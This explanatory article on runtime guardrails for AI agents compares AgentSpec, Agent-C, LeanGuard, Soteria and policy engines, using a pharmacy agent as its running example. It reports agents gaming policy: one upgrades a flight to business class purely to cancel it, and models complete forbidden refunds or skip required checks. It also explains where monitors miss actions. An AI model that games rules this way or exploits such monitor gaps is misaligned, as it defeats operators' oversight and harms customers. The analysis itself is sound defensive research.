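The pharmacist will probably approve the e-mail, because it is what they asked for and they haven't read the study. AgentSpec has worked as intended, since a person saw the message, but the overstatement still reaches forty branches.

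If the model instead added the address of the supplement's manufacturer, `@company_only` would also fire, and `stop` would end the whole task, so the pharmacist would have to start again. With `llm_self_examine` in place of `stop`, the model would get feedback that it had broken the rule and could send the note without the extra address.

In this version, both rules fire on the same e-mail. The formal definition applies the enforcements of every rule that fires, but the language has no way to rank rules. Depending on the order in which the software processes them, the pharmacist might have to approve an e-mail that the other rule then blocks.

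### Dangerous code

Wang and colleagues first tested AgentSpec on an agent that writes and runs Python code. They used RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 test cases, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. In one test case, the agent is asked to add a destructive alias for the `sudo` command to the administrator's start-up file.

The researchers wrote 25 rules by hand from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks. One rule covers programs that spread content from untrusted websites. It requires a person to inspect the program if two predicates are true: the program requests a page from a site not on an approved list, and it writes something out. The predicates check only the source code and don't trace whether the program prints the downloaded page or something else. Wang and colleagues accept that tracing the data would make the rule more accurate, but consider this version sufficient as a first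 safeguard.

The agent ran code, or tried to, in 422 of the 750 cases. According to the researchers, it refused in the rest, so the model's own training stopped 44 percent of the requests before any rule applied. For example, it refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files. The 2025 preprint gives results for each kind of risk. The table below groups the 18 kinds in which the rules flagged nearly everything and the researchers allowed none of what was flagged.

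| Kind of risk | Programs the agent tried to run | Flagged | Flagged, then allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-channel vulnerability | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| Missing default case | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate key in a list | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Listing sensitive files | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Writing risky content into files | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| Monitoring the system | 15 | 14 | 14 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 24 | 24 | 24 |
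| The other 18 kinds | 276 | 272 | 0 |
| All 25 kinds | 422 | 333 | 58 |

The main claim is that AgentSpec prevents unsafe executions in over 90 percent of cases, and Wang and colleagues repeat it in the abstract of the ICSE version. The table's totals give 79 percent (333 of 422).

Part of the gap comes from programs that did not contain the flaw the agent was asked to write. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in the categories for missing default cases and duplicate keys, but inspection showed that the agent had written correct code in those cases. In the remaining categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent.

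That count still includes programs that turned out to be harmless. The researchers inspected every flagged program and let 58 run (the same number as before, by coincidence), including all 24 flagged for unsafe deserialisation. Deserialisation turns stored data back into Python objects, which is dangerous when an attacker supplies the data, but here the data were fixed in the script. If these 58 are also reasonably counted as safe, the rules caught 275 of 306 unsafe programs, just under 90 percent, so the headline figure is about right.

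Of the 31 programs that remained unflagged, 22 had side-channel vulnerabilities. Such a program leaks a secret indirectly, for instance by taking slightly longer to reject a password whose first letters are correct. No single suspicious command reveals the flaw, so a predicate that searches source code for known patterns can easily miss it.

The word "prevents" is stronger than the test supports. AgentSpec sent the flagged programs to the user for inspection, and the researchers played the user. They knew that every request came from a collection of dangerous ones, and they examined each program's behaviour and its effects on the system. A busy programmer with an approval button would approve more of the flagged programs.

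The test also doesn't include any ordinary programming work, so it gives no false-positive rate. Even among requests meant to cause harm, 17 percent of the alarms were for programs that the researchers judged harmless. Most programs in normal use are harmless, so the share of alarms that are false would probably be much higher there.

### Household robots and driving software

The test with household robots includes dangerous tasks and their safe counterparts from SafeAgentBench, a collection of instructions for simulated robots. In one dangerous task, the robot fills a mug with water and pours it onto a laptop; in the safe version, it pours the water onto a houseplant.

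Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out 15 percent of the instructions that risked an electric shock, 29 percent of those that risked a fire, and 79 percent of those that would break or drop something. With AgentSpec, it carried out none of the hazardous instructions in any of the ten hazard classes. In one class, liquid and spill damage, it had carried out none even without AgentSpec.

With the rules in place, the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell modestly, from 58.62 to 54.26 percent, a relative drop of about 7 percent. *Symbolic Guardrails for Domain-Specific Agents* (2026) reports no such loss for its own code-based rules, which suggests that the loss depends on how well the rules fit the job. Even without rules, the robot failed at about two in five safe tasks, so some of the dangerous tasks it left undone in the first run may have been beyond its abilities.

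The pouring rule is an example of how Wang and colleagues reached zero. Its trigger is `pour`, its predicate is `!is_into_wettable_object`, and its enforcement is `stop`. The function behind the predicate has a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants. A laptop isn't on the list, so the robot stops before the last step of the task. This rule covers 96 of the 250 dangerous tasks, and 12 rules cover them all.

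Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that the rules generalise, and within the benchmark they do. But two in five of the benchmark's tasks involve pouring, so a few well-chosen rules can cover many of them, and a real kitchen has more variety. The researchers also say they developed the rules on a tenth of the risky cases and tested them on the rest, to avoid rules that fit only the examples their writers had seen. The coding test can't have followed this procedure, at least for the hand-written rules, because its table includes all 30 cases of each kind.

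The third test used Apollo, Baidu's software for self-driving cars, in eight scenarios in which it had caused a collision, broken a traffic law or got stuck. In one, the car entered a junction on a red light, and in another it drove faster than 30 km/h in fog or rain. AgentSpec translated its rules into settings for Apollo's motion planner. The rule against collisions, for example, fires when the vehicle in front is closer than 10 metres, and sets the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. With AgentSpec's rules applied, every run in all eight scenarios complied with the law.

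Wang and colleagues took both the scenarios and the rules from FixDrive, an earlier system that repairs the behaviour of self-driving cars. The perfect score therefore shows that AgentSpec can express existing repairs and apply them correctly, but it is weak evidence about what would happen on roads for which nobody has written a rule.

AgentSpec checks its rules quickly. Reading in the rules took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Evaluating the predicates took 2.83 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose tasks lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose tasks lasted 9.82 seconds. These figures exclude enforcement time. Stopping a task is almost instant, but self-examination adds another model call, and user inspection takes as long as the user needs.

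### Rules written by a model

Writing rules by hand takes effort, so Wang and colleagues also had o1, then OpenAI's strongest language model, write them. The prompt described the agent and its tools and included three sample rules with their functions. For the coding agent and the robot, it also included a tenth of the risky cases, and the researchers tested the generated rules on the rest. For the car, the prompt included no example scenarios.

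| Agent | Rules written by o1 | Cases for testing | Share of risky cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 25 | 675 | 87.26% |
| Household robot | 10 | 225 | 95.56% |
| Driving software | 6 | 8 | 62.50% |

The coding result of 87.26 percent is not comparable with the 79 percent for the hand-written rules, because the two tests must have counted different things. The coding result means that the rules caught 589 of the 675 cases, but in the earlier test the agent tried to run only 422 programs in total.

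The robot result has a more serious problem, because Wang and colleagues report it inconsistently. Their abstract gives a precision (the share of blocked cases that are really dangerous) of 95.56 percent and a recall (the share of dangerous cases that the rules block) of 70.96 percent. But the results section gives 95.56 percent as the share of risky cases that the rules caught. That share is the recall, so the recall can't also be 70.96 percent.

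The precision and recall labels appear to be swapped. Catching 215 of the 225 test cases gives 95.56 percent recall, and no whole number of cases out of 225 gives 70.96 percent. But if the rules blocked 215 dangerous tasks and 88 safe ones, then 215 of the 303 blocked tasks, or 70.96 percent, were dangerous, and that is precision. The number 88 is a reconstruction, and the researchers may have counted differently. It fits their explanation that they could calculate the second figure because the benchmark includes safe tasks, since only precision depends on safe tasks.

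If the abstract's labels are correct, the rules rarely block anything harmless but miss 29 percent of the dangers. If the labels should be swapped, the rules miss about 4 percent of the dangers, but nearly three in ten of the tasks they block are safe. Wang and colleagues kept the original labels in the abstract of the ICSE version.

The reported errors include rules that block safe actions and rules that miss unsafe ones. One guideline for the robot was "Do not pour liquids to prevent unsafe results", and o1 turned it into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. The rule about not misplacing a lighted candle failed because the function didn't check whether the robot was picking up a lighted candle. Another function didn't flag a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

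For the coding agent, o1 tended to copy its examples too closely. When the task was to protect important configuration files, the function might recognise only the files and folders named in the examples and ignore similar ones next to them.

With the driving software, o1's rules handled five of the eight scenarios. They failed in both scenarios with traffic lights because they didn't specify the right behaviour. In the fog-and-rain scenario, o1 applied the speed limit only to the fast lane. Its rule against collisions worked, but it made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule has the car keep its distance, yield or overtake smoothly.

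Newer models write much better code than o1 and would probably avoid some of these mistakes, but that doesn't help much when a requirement is vague. The guideline about pouring doesn't state which results are unsafe, and Wang and colleagues conclude that people should formulate such requirements more precisely. The line that the pharmacy's lawyers might add, "Do not overstate what the research shows", is just as vague. A model could easily turn it into a function that blocks every e-mail about a product.

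A model-written rule is still easier to control than a model judge. The model writes the rule once, as code that a developer can read and correct before the agent runs, and the code then gives the same result for the same input. A ban on all pouring, for example, would be obvious to anyone who read the function.

Later work takes the rules from instructions that developers have already written. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) derives executable checks from the files where software teams tell coding agents how to work on a project.

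### What the predicates have to know

AgentSpec ensures that a rule fires when its predicates return true. Someone else has to supply the functions that determine whether the predicates return true at the right moments, and those functions contain all of AgentSpec's information about payments, laptops or e-mails.

Some predicates need only a list or a measurement. `is_to_family_member` can look up an account, and `obstacle_distance_leq(n)` compares a distance with a number. These predicates are exact as long as the list is complete and the sensor works. An outdated list can block safe actions or allow harmful ones, depending on what it lists. The robot's list contains objects that are allowed to get wet, so the robot can't fill a new saucepan until someone adds it. If the list instead contained objects that must stay dry, the robot could pour water over a new laptop.

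Other predicates search for patterns in text. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting file deletion with a function that looks for a command such as `os.system("rm")` in the agent's code. This search would miss a Python program that deletes a whole folder with `shutil.rmtree`. A looser search for the letters "rm" would find more deletions but would also flag every program that contains the word "confirm" or "format".

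Other predicates depend on what a text means. Wang and colleagues mention `contains_sensitive_info`, for messages that disclose private information. A remark about a customer's illness has no fixed form, so the developer would probably have the function call a model judge. AgentSpec would treat the judge's guess like the result of a list look-up. The rule would look the same, so a manager reading it could not tell that it now had an error rate. The check would also take much longer than a few milliseconds.

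Triggers have a similar weakness, because a rule on `SendEmail` covers only that tool. If the pharmacy chain later let its agent run Python code, it would need another rule on `PythonREPL`. That rule's predicate would have to recognise code that sends e-mail, which again means searching text for patterns.

The grammar would also accept a predicate named `overstates_study`. Its function would have access to both the study and the planned e-mail, because the trajectory contains them, while the basic self-check rail in NeMo Guardrails receives only the reply. But a programmer still has to decide what the function does. A search for the word "causes" would block the sentence "The study does not show that the supplement causes longer sleep" and allow "This supplement makes adults sleep longer." A model judge could compare the e-mail with the study, but it would need instructions on how much an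 observational study of 40 people can support, and AgentSpec provides none.

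## Rules that depend on history and state

Suppose the pharmacy chain also lets its agent handle online orders, with the rule "refund an order only after checking the customer's identity, and only once". A request to refund order A17 reads the same whether or not the agent has checked the customer's identity, and whether or not the order has already been refunded. To apply the rule, a check therefore has to look at the agent's earlier steps as well as the request. It also has to look at the chain's database, because a shop assistant may have refunded the order yesterday.

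Agents break these rules often enough to matter. Sankar and colleagues sorted the 1,702 calls that their guardrail, LeanGuard, stopped in customer-service tests. In 411 of them, the agent had skipped a required earlier step, such as looking up a booking before cancelling it, and 338 would have changed something without the customer's confirmation. A call can be in both groups. However, 164 of the 411 calls with a skipped step broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's policy.

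A run can also go wrong when every step looks fine. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent whose customer wanted to cancel two reservations. The agent upgraded one of them to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The airline's policy allows upgrades and business-class cancellations but not this workaround, yet the benchmark gave the run full marks.

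Ramnauth and colleagues write that NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI typically constrain single inputs and outputs, and don't enforce rules over a long interaction. That fairly describes how people use them, but a developer could require an identity check before a refund with a Colang flow in NeMo Guardrails, or with an AgentSpec predicate that reads the whole trajectory. These frameworks lack a way to state the rule itself so that software can evaluate it at every step and perhaps prove something about it.

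### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists divide rules about a whole run into safety properties and liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad, though not necessarily dangerous, never happens. A run that breaks this kind of rule does so at a particular step, and nothing the agent does later can repair the run. "No refund before an identity check" and "no second refund" are both safety properties.

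A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent sends the customer a receipt after every refund. An unfinished run cannot break this rule, because the agent could still send the receipt later.

Let $P$ be the set of runs that satisfy a property. $P$ is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in $P$. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning can be extended to a run in $P$.

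A monitor that can only watch the agent and stop it can enforce safety properties if it reads each action before the action takes effect, because it can stop the agent just before the step that would break the rule. It cannot enforce a liveness property, such as a requirement that the agent eventually send a receipt, because no single step breaks the rule and stopping the agent would only ensure that the receipt is never sent. The computer scientist Fred Schneider described this limit for security monitors in 2000.

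Yliès Falcone and colleagues later studied monitors that can also hold an action and release it later, which lets them enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The pharmacy's monitor could hold the refund until the agent had written the receipt, then release both. This doesn't work when the later step depends on the earlier one. For example, one rule that He and colleagues use requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, which the agent can't do while the monitor is holding the write.

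The monitor can also check for missing receipts when the agent proposes to finish, and send the agent back to write them. But if the agent runs out of steps first, the customer has a refund without a receipt, and the monitor can only report the omission.

### The refund rule in five steps

A record of the agent's tool calls, with their arguments and results, is enough to apply the refund rule within one run. Let $c' \prec c$ mean that call $c'$ came before call $c$. Then for every call $c$ to `refund`,

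$$\exists\, c' \in \text{check\_identity}:\; c' \prec c,\;\; c'.\text{order} = c.\text{order},\;\; c'.\text{result} = \text{true}$$

$$\text{and}\quad \nexists\, c'' \in \text{refund}:\; c'' \prec c,\;\; c''.\text{order} = c.\text{order}.$$

Before each call, the monitor adds the proposed call to the record and tests whether the formula still holds. If it doesn't, the monitor blocks the call and removes it from the record.

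| Step | Proposed call | What the record contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `get_order(A17)` | Nothing yet | Allow, since the rule doesn't mention this tool |
| 2 | `refund(A17)` | The order look-up | Block, since there is no identity check |
| 3 | `check_identity(A17)` | The order look-up | Allow; the check returns "true" |
| 4 | `refund(A17)` | The look-up and a successful check for A17 | Allow; the payment goes out, but the reply gets lost |
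| 5 | `refund(A17)` | The same, plus a refund for A17 | Block, since this would be a second refund |

The agent proposes the same call three times, and only one should go through. The last verdict also depends on when the software records the refund. If it waited for the payment system's reply, the record at step 5 would contain no refund and the customer would be refunded twice.

The order numbers matter too. Without them, a successful check for one customer would open the way to a refund for another.

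A rule of the same form could apply to the note about the sleep supplement, for example "search the research papers before e-mailing more than five branches about a product". The pharmacy agent did search and found a study, so the monitor would let the note through. The e-mail would still say "This supplement makes adults sleep longer", because the rule checks only the order of the calls.

### Agent-C: checks while the model writes the call

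*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* presents Agent-C, a system with its own language for rules about order. The main forms are these:

| Form | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `Before` | Whenever the agent calls P, it must already have called Q |
| `After` | Whenever the agent calls P, it must call Q at some later point |
| `Seq` | The agent must call P and later Q at least once |
| `Forall` | Every call to P must meet a condition |
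| `Exists` | At least one call to P must meet a condition |

Conditions can compare the arguments of the two calls, use the output of an earlier call, and query the current state of the tools. In this language the refund rule could look like this:

```text
before(
  refund(order=o), True,
  c:check_identity(order=p),
  o == p && output(c) == "match" &&
  state(already_refunded(o)) == false
)
```

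The function `already_refunded` reads the chain's database, so the rule also detects a refund made at the shop counter yesterday. The tools' developers have to supply such functions, which may read the state but not change it.

Checking state can show whether an action is allowed when the history of earlier actions does not. In one test case in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, a user demands a refund to a PayPal account for an order paid by credit card. The shop's policy permits refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its system prompt but still tried to make the PayPal refund. Agent-C compared the requested method with the one in the order database, and the agent refused and passed the case to a person.

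Translating an English policy into a formula can lose a requirement. The formula for this policy accepts a payment method that matches the original one or has "gift_card" in its name. The English policy requires a gift card that the customer already has, which the formula alone doesn't test.

Agent-C checks proposed calls with Z3, a program that determines whether logical formulas can all be true together. It translates the rules, the run so far and the proposed call into formulas, then uses Z3 to check whether any continuation of the run would satisfy the rules. If one exists, the call may go ahead. For example, if a rule says that the agent must close any file it opens, the agent can still open a file because it can close it later.

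Most guardrails accept or reject a call after the model has written all of it. Agent-C checks the call while the model is writing it, at least with models whose weights are public. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Agent-C has it write the function name and then each argument, and checks that each argument has the right type. After the last argument, Z3 checks the whole call. If the call breaks a rule, Agent-C deletes the tokens back to the function name and has the model try again, with a penalty on the version that failed.

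Deleting and rewriting requires probabilities that commercial providers don't expose, so with GPT-5 or Claude, Agent-C sends the whole prompt again after each failure. The researchers compared the two methods on a small model, Qwen3-8B. In retail tasks, deleting and rewriting used 359 output tokens per model call, compared with 600 for prompting again, and the agent completed 42 percent of tasks within the rules, compared with 37 percent. If the model finds no acceptable tool call within a set number of attempts, Agent-C records an error for the model to read at its next step.

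The researchers prove that if a run complied with the rules before a call, and Agent-C released the call, the run still complies after it. A run "complies" here if the rules can still be satisfied, so the theorem guarantees safety properties but not liveness properties. Agent-C handles the end of the run separately, marking the run as ending in error if the agent stops while a file is still open. The proof assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. That assumption could fail in a working pharmacy, where the shop assistant and the agent might refund the same order in the same second.

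On retail tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, an unguarded Qwen3-32B agent followed the policy in 38 percent of tasks and completed 26 percent of tasks without breaking it. Agent-C raised these figures to 100 and 53 percent. AgentSpec reached 84 and 37 percent, and DynaGuard, a model judge, reached 77 and 10 percent. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec completed 39 percent without breaking the policy, slightly more than Agent-C's 36 percent.

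An AgentSpec predicate is an ordinary function, so a developer can have it query the order database. The researchers, who wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, nevertheless object that AgentSpec can't express conditions on the state of the tools. The result is better evidence of how much work the rule language saves than of what AgentSpec can enforce.

Frontier models break fewer rules on their own, though this depends heavily on how the customer behaves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the retail policy in 93 percent of ordinary tasks. In 17 tasks where the simulated customer tried to get something forbidden, it followed the policy in only 4 and completed the harmful request in 5. With Agent-C, it completed none of the harmful requests.

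### LeanGuard: trusted records and a proved decision

Sankar and colleagues focus more on what counts as evidence. A model's output can include a claim that a customer has agreed to something, and an attacker can plant the same claim in a document the agent reads. LeanGuard therefore ignores claims in model and tool outputs. Before each decision, trusted software takes a snapshot of the shop's database, and LeanGuard evaluates the rules using that snapshot and its own log of earlier events.

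A customer's confirmation can be used only once, for a particular action with particular arguments and a particular state of the database. If a customer agrees to exchange a pair of shoes and the agent then proposes a different pair, the old confirmation doesn't count.

LeanGuard also logs a refund just before sending it. If the reply gets lost, as at step 4 of the pharmacy trace, the refund stays in the log as "outcome unknown" and the rule blocks a retry.

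Its rules are of three types. A permit states which actions an agent may take at all, a requirement adds a condition, and a forbid rules an action out. LeanGuard allows a call in context $c$ only if

$$\text{some permit holds}\;\wedge\;\text{all requirements hold}\;\wedge\;\text{no forbid holds}\;\wedge\;\text{no error occurred}.$$

Only the rules that apply to the call count. Unlike in AgentSpec, an action without a permit fails by default.

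Without the condition about errors, a negative statement such as "there is no earlier refund" could come out as true just because the database didn't answer. LeanGuard treats a missing answer as an error and blocks the call.

The rules have three operators for referring to past events. `PREVIOUS` refers to the last relevant event, `ONCE` to any earlier event in the log, and `SINCE` to a condition that has held continuously since some event. A developer can restrict each operator to a single order or customer, or to a period of time.

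Sankar and colleagues prove that the program evaluating these rules gives the answer their logical definition requires for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so they don't slow down tool calls. AgentSpec has no comparable proof, and a bug in its interpreter could let a forbidden action through even if every rule is written correctly.

The proof assumes that the snapshot reflects the real database, that every call with consequences passes through LeanGuard, and that the rules match the company's English policy. Someone has to check these assumptions by other means. A model drafted the rules and people corrected them by hand, and the proof would not reveal a mistake in this step. The proof also does not cover turning a conversation into a confirmation. In the tests, a language model did this and sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly.

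In a second test, on a collection of attacks called DTap, strict rules also blocked legitimate work. Sankar and colleagues allowed the agents to read records but not change them. Attacks in which the user asks for something harmful succeeded in 57.9 percent of cases without LeanGuard and 5.9 percent with it. The agents' success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because most of those tasks require changing something. Only the telecom tasks fairly test both how well LeanGuard blocks attacks and how well it permits legitimate work, since they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the attack success rate fell from 55.1 to 2.4 percent, while the success rate on legitimate tasks stayed at 75 percent.

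LeanGuard checks only tool calls, but some attacks do their harm in the text of the answer. In customer service and travel, these attacks still succeeded in 30.2 percent of episodes with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0 percent without it. LeanGuard would not check the pharmacist's answer about the supplement either.

Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for small changes that would make a blocked call acceptable. Of 252 calls that failed because of an argument's value, the search found a provably acceptable version for 88, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. They ran this search after the tests had finished, so it is unknown how much it would help an agent during a task.

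### Soteria: checking the plan first

A monitor may block a bad step too late to be useful. For example, the agent may already have cancelled a customer's old flight when it finds that it can't book the new one. Soteria, by He and colleagues, addresses this by having the agent write a plan and checking the plan before any tool runs.

A Soteria plan is a small program with branches. Suppose a customer wants to cancel a reservation, and the airline's policy requires the agent to check that no flight in it has departed. The model's plan looks up the reservation, computes the hours since booking, and cancels if at most 24 have passed, without checking for departures. Soteria translates the plan and the policy into Dafny, a programming language with an automatic prover, which examines every path through the plan. The prover finds a path that reaches "cancel" with no departure check before it,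 and the model gets an explanation and tries again, up to eight times.

Dafny also checks whether each call in the plan has valid arguments and whether the plan can get stuck. To keep plans short, Soteria has a library of sub-plans for standard procedures such as cancelling or refunding. In one of the tests, 65 of 68 plans passed with these sub-plans, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

Checking the plan makes liveness properties easier to handle. If the agent must read each file back after writing it, that rule becomes a condition on every path that ends in success, and Dafny can reject a plan that lacks the final read. In Soteria's normal mode, the agent doesn't have to follow the plan, so a monitor also checks each proposed call against the rules and looks for unmet obligations at the end. A strict mode permits only the steps in the plan.

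The plan's guarantee holds only if the descriptions of what the tools do are accurate and the plan has no loops. When a call fails in strict mode, for example because the network timed out, the model gets the error and tries again. If a refund went through despite the error, the retry could pay it twice unless the payment tool rejects duplicates. LeanGuard is safer here because it logs the refund first.

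### Soteria against NeMo Guardrails and AgentSpec

He and colleagues compared Soteria with other guardrails on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They report the share of tasks that the agent completed, whether or not it broke a rule, the share that it completed without breaking a rule, and the share in which it broke no rule, whether or not it completed the task. The table gives these percentages for the weakest of the four models on the airline tasks and the strongest on the retail tasks.

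| Agent and tasks | Guardrail | Completed | Completed, no violation | No violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, airline | None | 48.0 | 34.0 | 64.0 |
| | NeMo Guardrails | 46.0 | 40.0 | 76.0 |
| | AgentSpec | 60.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 |
| | Soteria | 60.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retail | None | 53.5 | 46.5 | 87.7 |
| | NeMo Guardrails | 43.0 | 38.6 | 86.8 |
| | AgentSpec | 44.7 | 37.7 | 88.6 |
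| | Soteria | 90.4 | 90.4 | 100.0 |

Like LeanGuard's count of zero forbidden calls, the 100 percent follows largely from the design, because the formulas that block calls also define the violations. He and colleagues corrected some of these formulas and added missing ones while auditing the results. Their published eligibility formula still accepts business class as a ground for cancellation without checking when the passenger got it, so it wouldn't by itself block the upgrade trick.

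He and his colleagues also configured the rival systems. For NeMo Guardrails, they wrote a rail that gives a model the proposed call, its arguments and the whole policy document, and has it judge whether the call complies. Their description doesn't mention a record of earlier calls. Without one, the model could only guess whether the identity check had taken place. But they also write that this set-up can block a write with no preceding read, so the model may have received some history. For AgentSpec, they translated their own formulas into its rules. A complete translation should have blocked nearly everything that Soteria's monitor blocked, so the remaining violations are probably due more to the translation than to the framework.

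The difference in the share of tasks completed is harder to dismiss, and it is very large for Opus on the retail tasks. The cause seems to be that Opus often failed to act without a guardrail. It took the necessary action in only 57 percent of the tasks that needed one, and in 23 tasks it handed the customer to a person after gathering all the information. Soteria's plan specified which action to take and when. This helped, but an unverified plan might have produced much of the same benefit.

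A test that added Soteria's parts one at a time supports the same conclusion. With GPT-5.4-mini, an agent with an unverified plan completed 44 percent of the airline tasks without a violation. Adding verification raised this to 46 percent, then sub-plans raised it to 50 and the monitor to 60. With Gemini 3 Flash, the corresponding figures were 32, 32, 38 and 62 percent. The monitor brought the largest gain with both models, but the test didn't include a monitor without a plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan adds to the monitor.

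The gap between Soteria and AgentSpec was also smaller when He and colleagues ran the airline tasks five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing Soteria three attempts at a plan instead of eight to save money. Soteria completed 50.8 percent of tasks without a violation and AgentSpec 48.0 percent, with overlapping margins of error. AgentSpec still broke rules in about one task in eleven. Soteria cost two to four times as much per task as an unguarded agent in the two settings in the table, because it makes a new plan each time the customer writes.

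### Predicting a violation

Pro2Guard tries to act before the agent proposes a forbidden step. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, explain that it models the agent as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move from one state to the next. From these it computes the probability $p(s)$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from state $s$:

$$p(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s \to s')\, p(s'),$$

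where $p$ is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a state from which the agent can't reach one. If the probability is too high, the system intervenes.

Suppose that in past runs the pharmacy agent usually checked the customer's identity after looking up an order, but in one run out of ten it tried to issue a refund straight away. The probability of a violation after a lookup is then 10 percent. If the chain set its limit at 5 percent, the system would intervene after every lookup, and nine of ten interventions would interrupt a run that would not have broken the rule. For a refund, a monitor can wait for the forbidden call and block it. Prediction makes more sense where blocking the last step would come too late, as with a vehicle that can no longer brake in time.

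### Policy engines in commercial products

Companies already have software that decides who may do what, and several vendors now apply it to agents. Toyoda and colleagues list more than a dozen gateways that check the traffic between an agent and its tools. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit makes a rule-based decision on every tool call that passes through it, and Microsoft's Agent 365 enforces policy when an agent calls a registered tool server. Developers write the policies for such products in general-purpose languages, including Cedar, CEL and Rego (the language of the Open Policy Agent engine).

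Policies in Cedar and similar languages are evaluated on one request at a time, using the caller's identity and whatever context the software supplies. They can apply the refund rule if another program keeps the history and adds "identity checked" and "not yet refunded" to the request. The policy then only checks these two facts, so that program has to be as reliable as LeanGuard's log.

He and Yu object that these engines treat the caller's identity and the context of the request as reliable evidence of the caller's intent. An agent with permission to shut down servers can misread the situation and shut down the main database, and the engine will allow it because the agent has permission. In their own system, the agent proposes an action with a justification, and the system checks the proposal against both the policy and the actual state of the servers. In their benchmark, policy rules blocked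 93 percent of the unsafe proposals, and a check that each proposal matched its justification caught the rest. He and Yu built both the system and the benchmark, so this result needs independent confirmation.

### How many actions a check covers

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the agent's actions pass through the monitor. To measure how far this holds, Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and worked out which of them a control checks from each place where companies install one.

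| Where the control is | Paths it checks, of 15 |
|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 |
| Gateway that also carries local tool traffic | 3 |
| Inside the agent's own software | 5 |
| In the operating system's kernel | 13 |

The counts exclude paths where the answer depends on how a company configures its system. Based on the documentation for AgentSpec and NeMo Guardrails, the researchers classify both as controls inside the agent's own software. Adding a gateway to such a control gave it more information about some calls but covered no additional paths.

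The table comes mostly from analysis. Toyoda and colleagues also ran 15 test actions that used four of the 15 paths, and compared each control's log with the operating system's record. The results matched the analysis for the gateways and the controls inside the agent's software. The kernel-level product checked 7 of the 15 actions, far fewer than its position would allow.

These figures measure only coverage. A path counts as checked if a control evaluates the action, even if it decides wrongly. The control with the widest coverage isn't the best one for the refund rule, because a control in the kernel can read file names and network addresses but not the tool's name or session, so it couldn't distinguish a refund from an order look-up. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a control inside the agent's software, which can read the call, with monitoring in the kernel, which can record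 most of what the agent does elsewhere.

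## Format rules, and which rules can be enforced exactly

Programs that receive an agent's output usually need it in a fixed form. If the pharmacy chain wants its staff website to show the source under each answer, a format guardrail makes sure the website can identify which part of the reply is the source. A format rule can be checked without a record of earlier steps, which the refund rule needs, or a judgement about what the text means, which a ban on overstatement needs.

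### A schema for the pharmacy's reply

Developers usually ask the model for JSON, a notation that writes data as named fields, and describe the fields they want in a language called JSON Schema. For the pharmacy agent, the schema could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "answer": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 300 },
    "citation": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^P\\d{4}$" },
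    "confidence": { "type": "string", "enum": ["low", "medium", "high"] }
  },
  "required": ["answer", "citation", "confidence"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All three fields have the type "string", which means text. The answer can have at most 300 characters. The citation must match the pattern of a letter P followed by four digits, which is how the chain numbers its papers. The `enum` line lists the permitted values for confidence. The last two lines make all three fields required and rule out any others. If confidence were a number instead, `minimum` and `maximum` could keep it between 0 and 1.

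A reply that gave its confidence as "very high" or cited "a recent study" would fail. But the pattern would accept P9999 even if no such paper existed. To prevent that, the software could build a new schema for each question that permits citations only to the papers the search has just returned. The agent could then no longer cite an invented paper, though it could still cite a real one for something the paper doesn't show.

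### Checking afterwards or masking as the model writes

The simplest way to enforce a schema is to let the model finish its reply, parse the text as JSON and compare each field with the schema. This works with any model, because the check needs only the text. The developer also has to decide what happens when a reply fails, and Guardrails AI's *Output Element* offers options that include repairing the reply, refusing it or asking the model again.

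Constrained decoding instead prevents output that breaks the schema. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software picks one. Before picking, the software removes, or masks, any token that would violate the schema.

Suppose the model has written the first two fields, the third field's name and the opening quotation mark of its value. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

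| Next token | Probability before masking | Allowed by the schema | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0.40 | Yes | 0.50 |
| medium | 0.24 | Yes | 0.30 |
| low | 0.16 | Yes | 0.20 |
| very | 0.15 | No | 0 |
| All others | 0.05 | No | 0 |

The allowed tokens have a total probability of $Z = 0.80$. The software divides each of their probabilities by $Z$, so that they add up to 1 again:

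$$p_{\text{masked}}(t) = \frac{p(t)}{Z} \ \text{ if the schema allows } t, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

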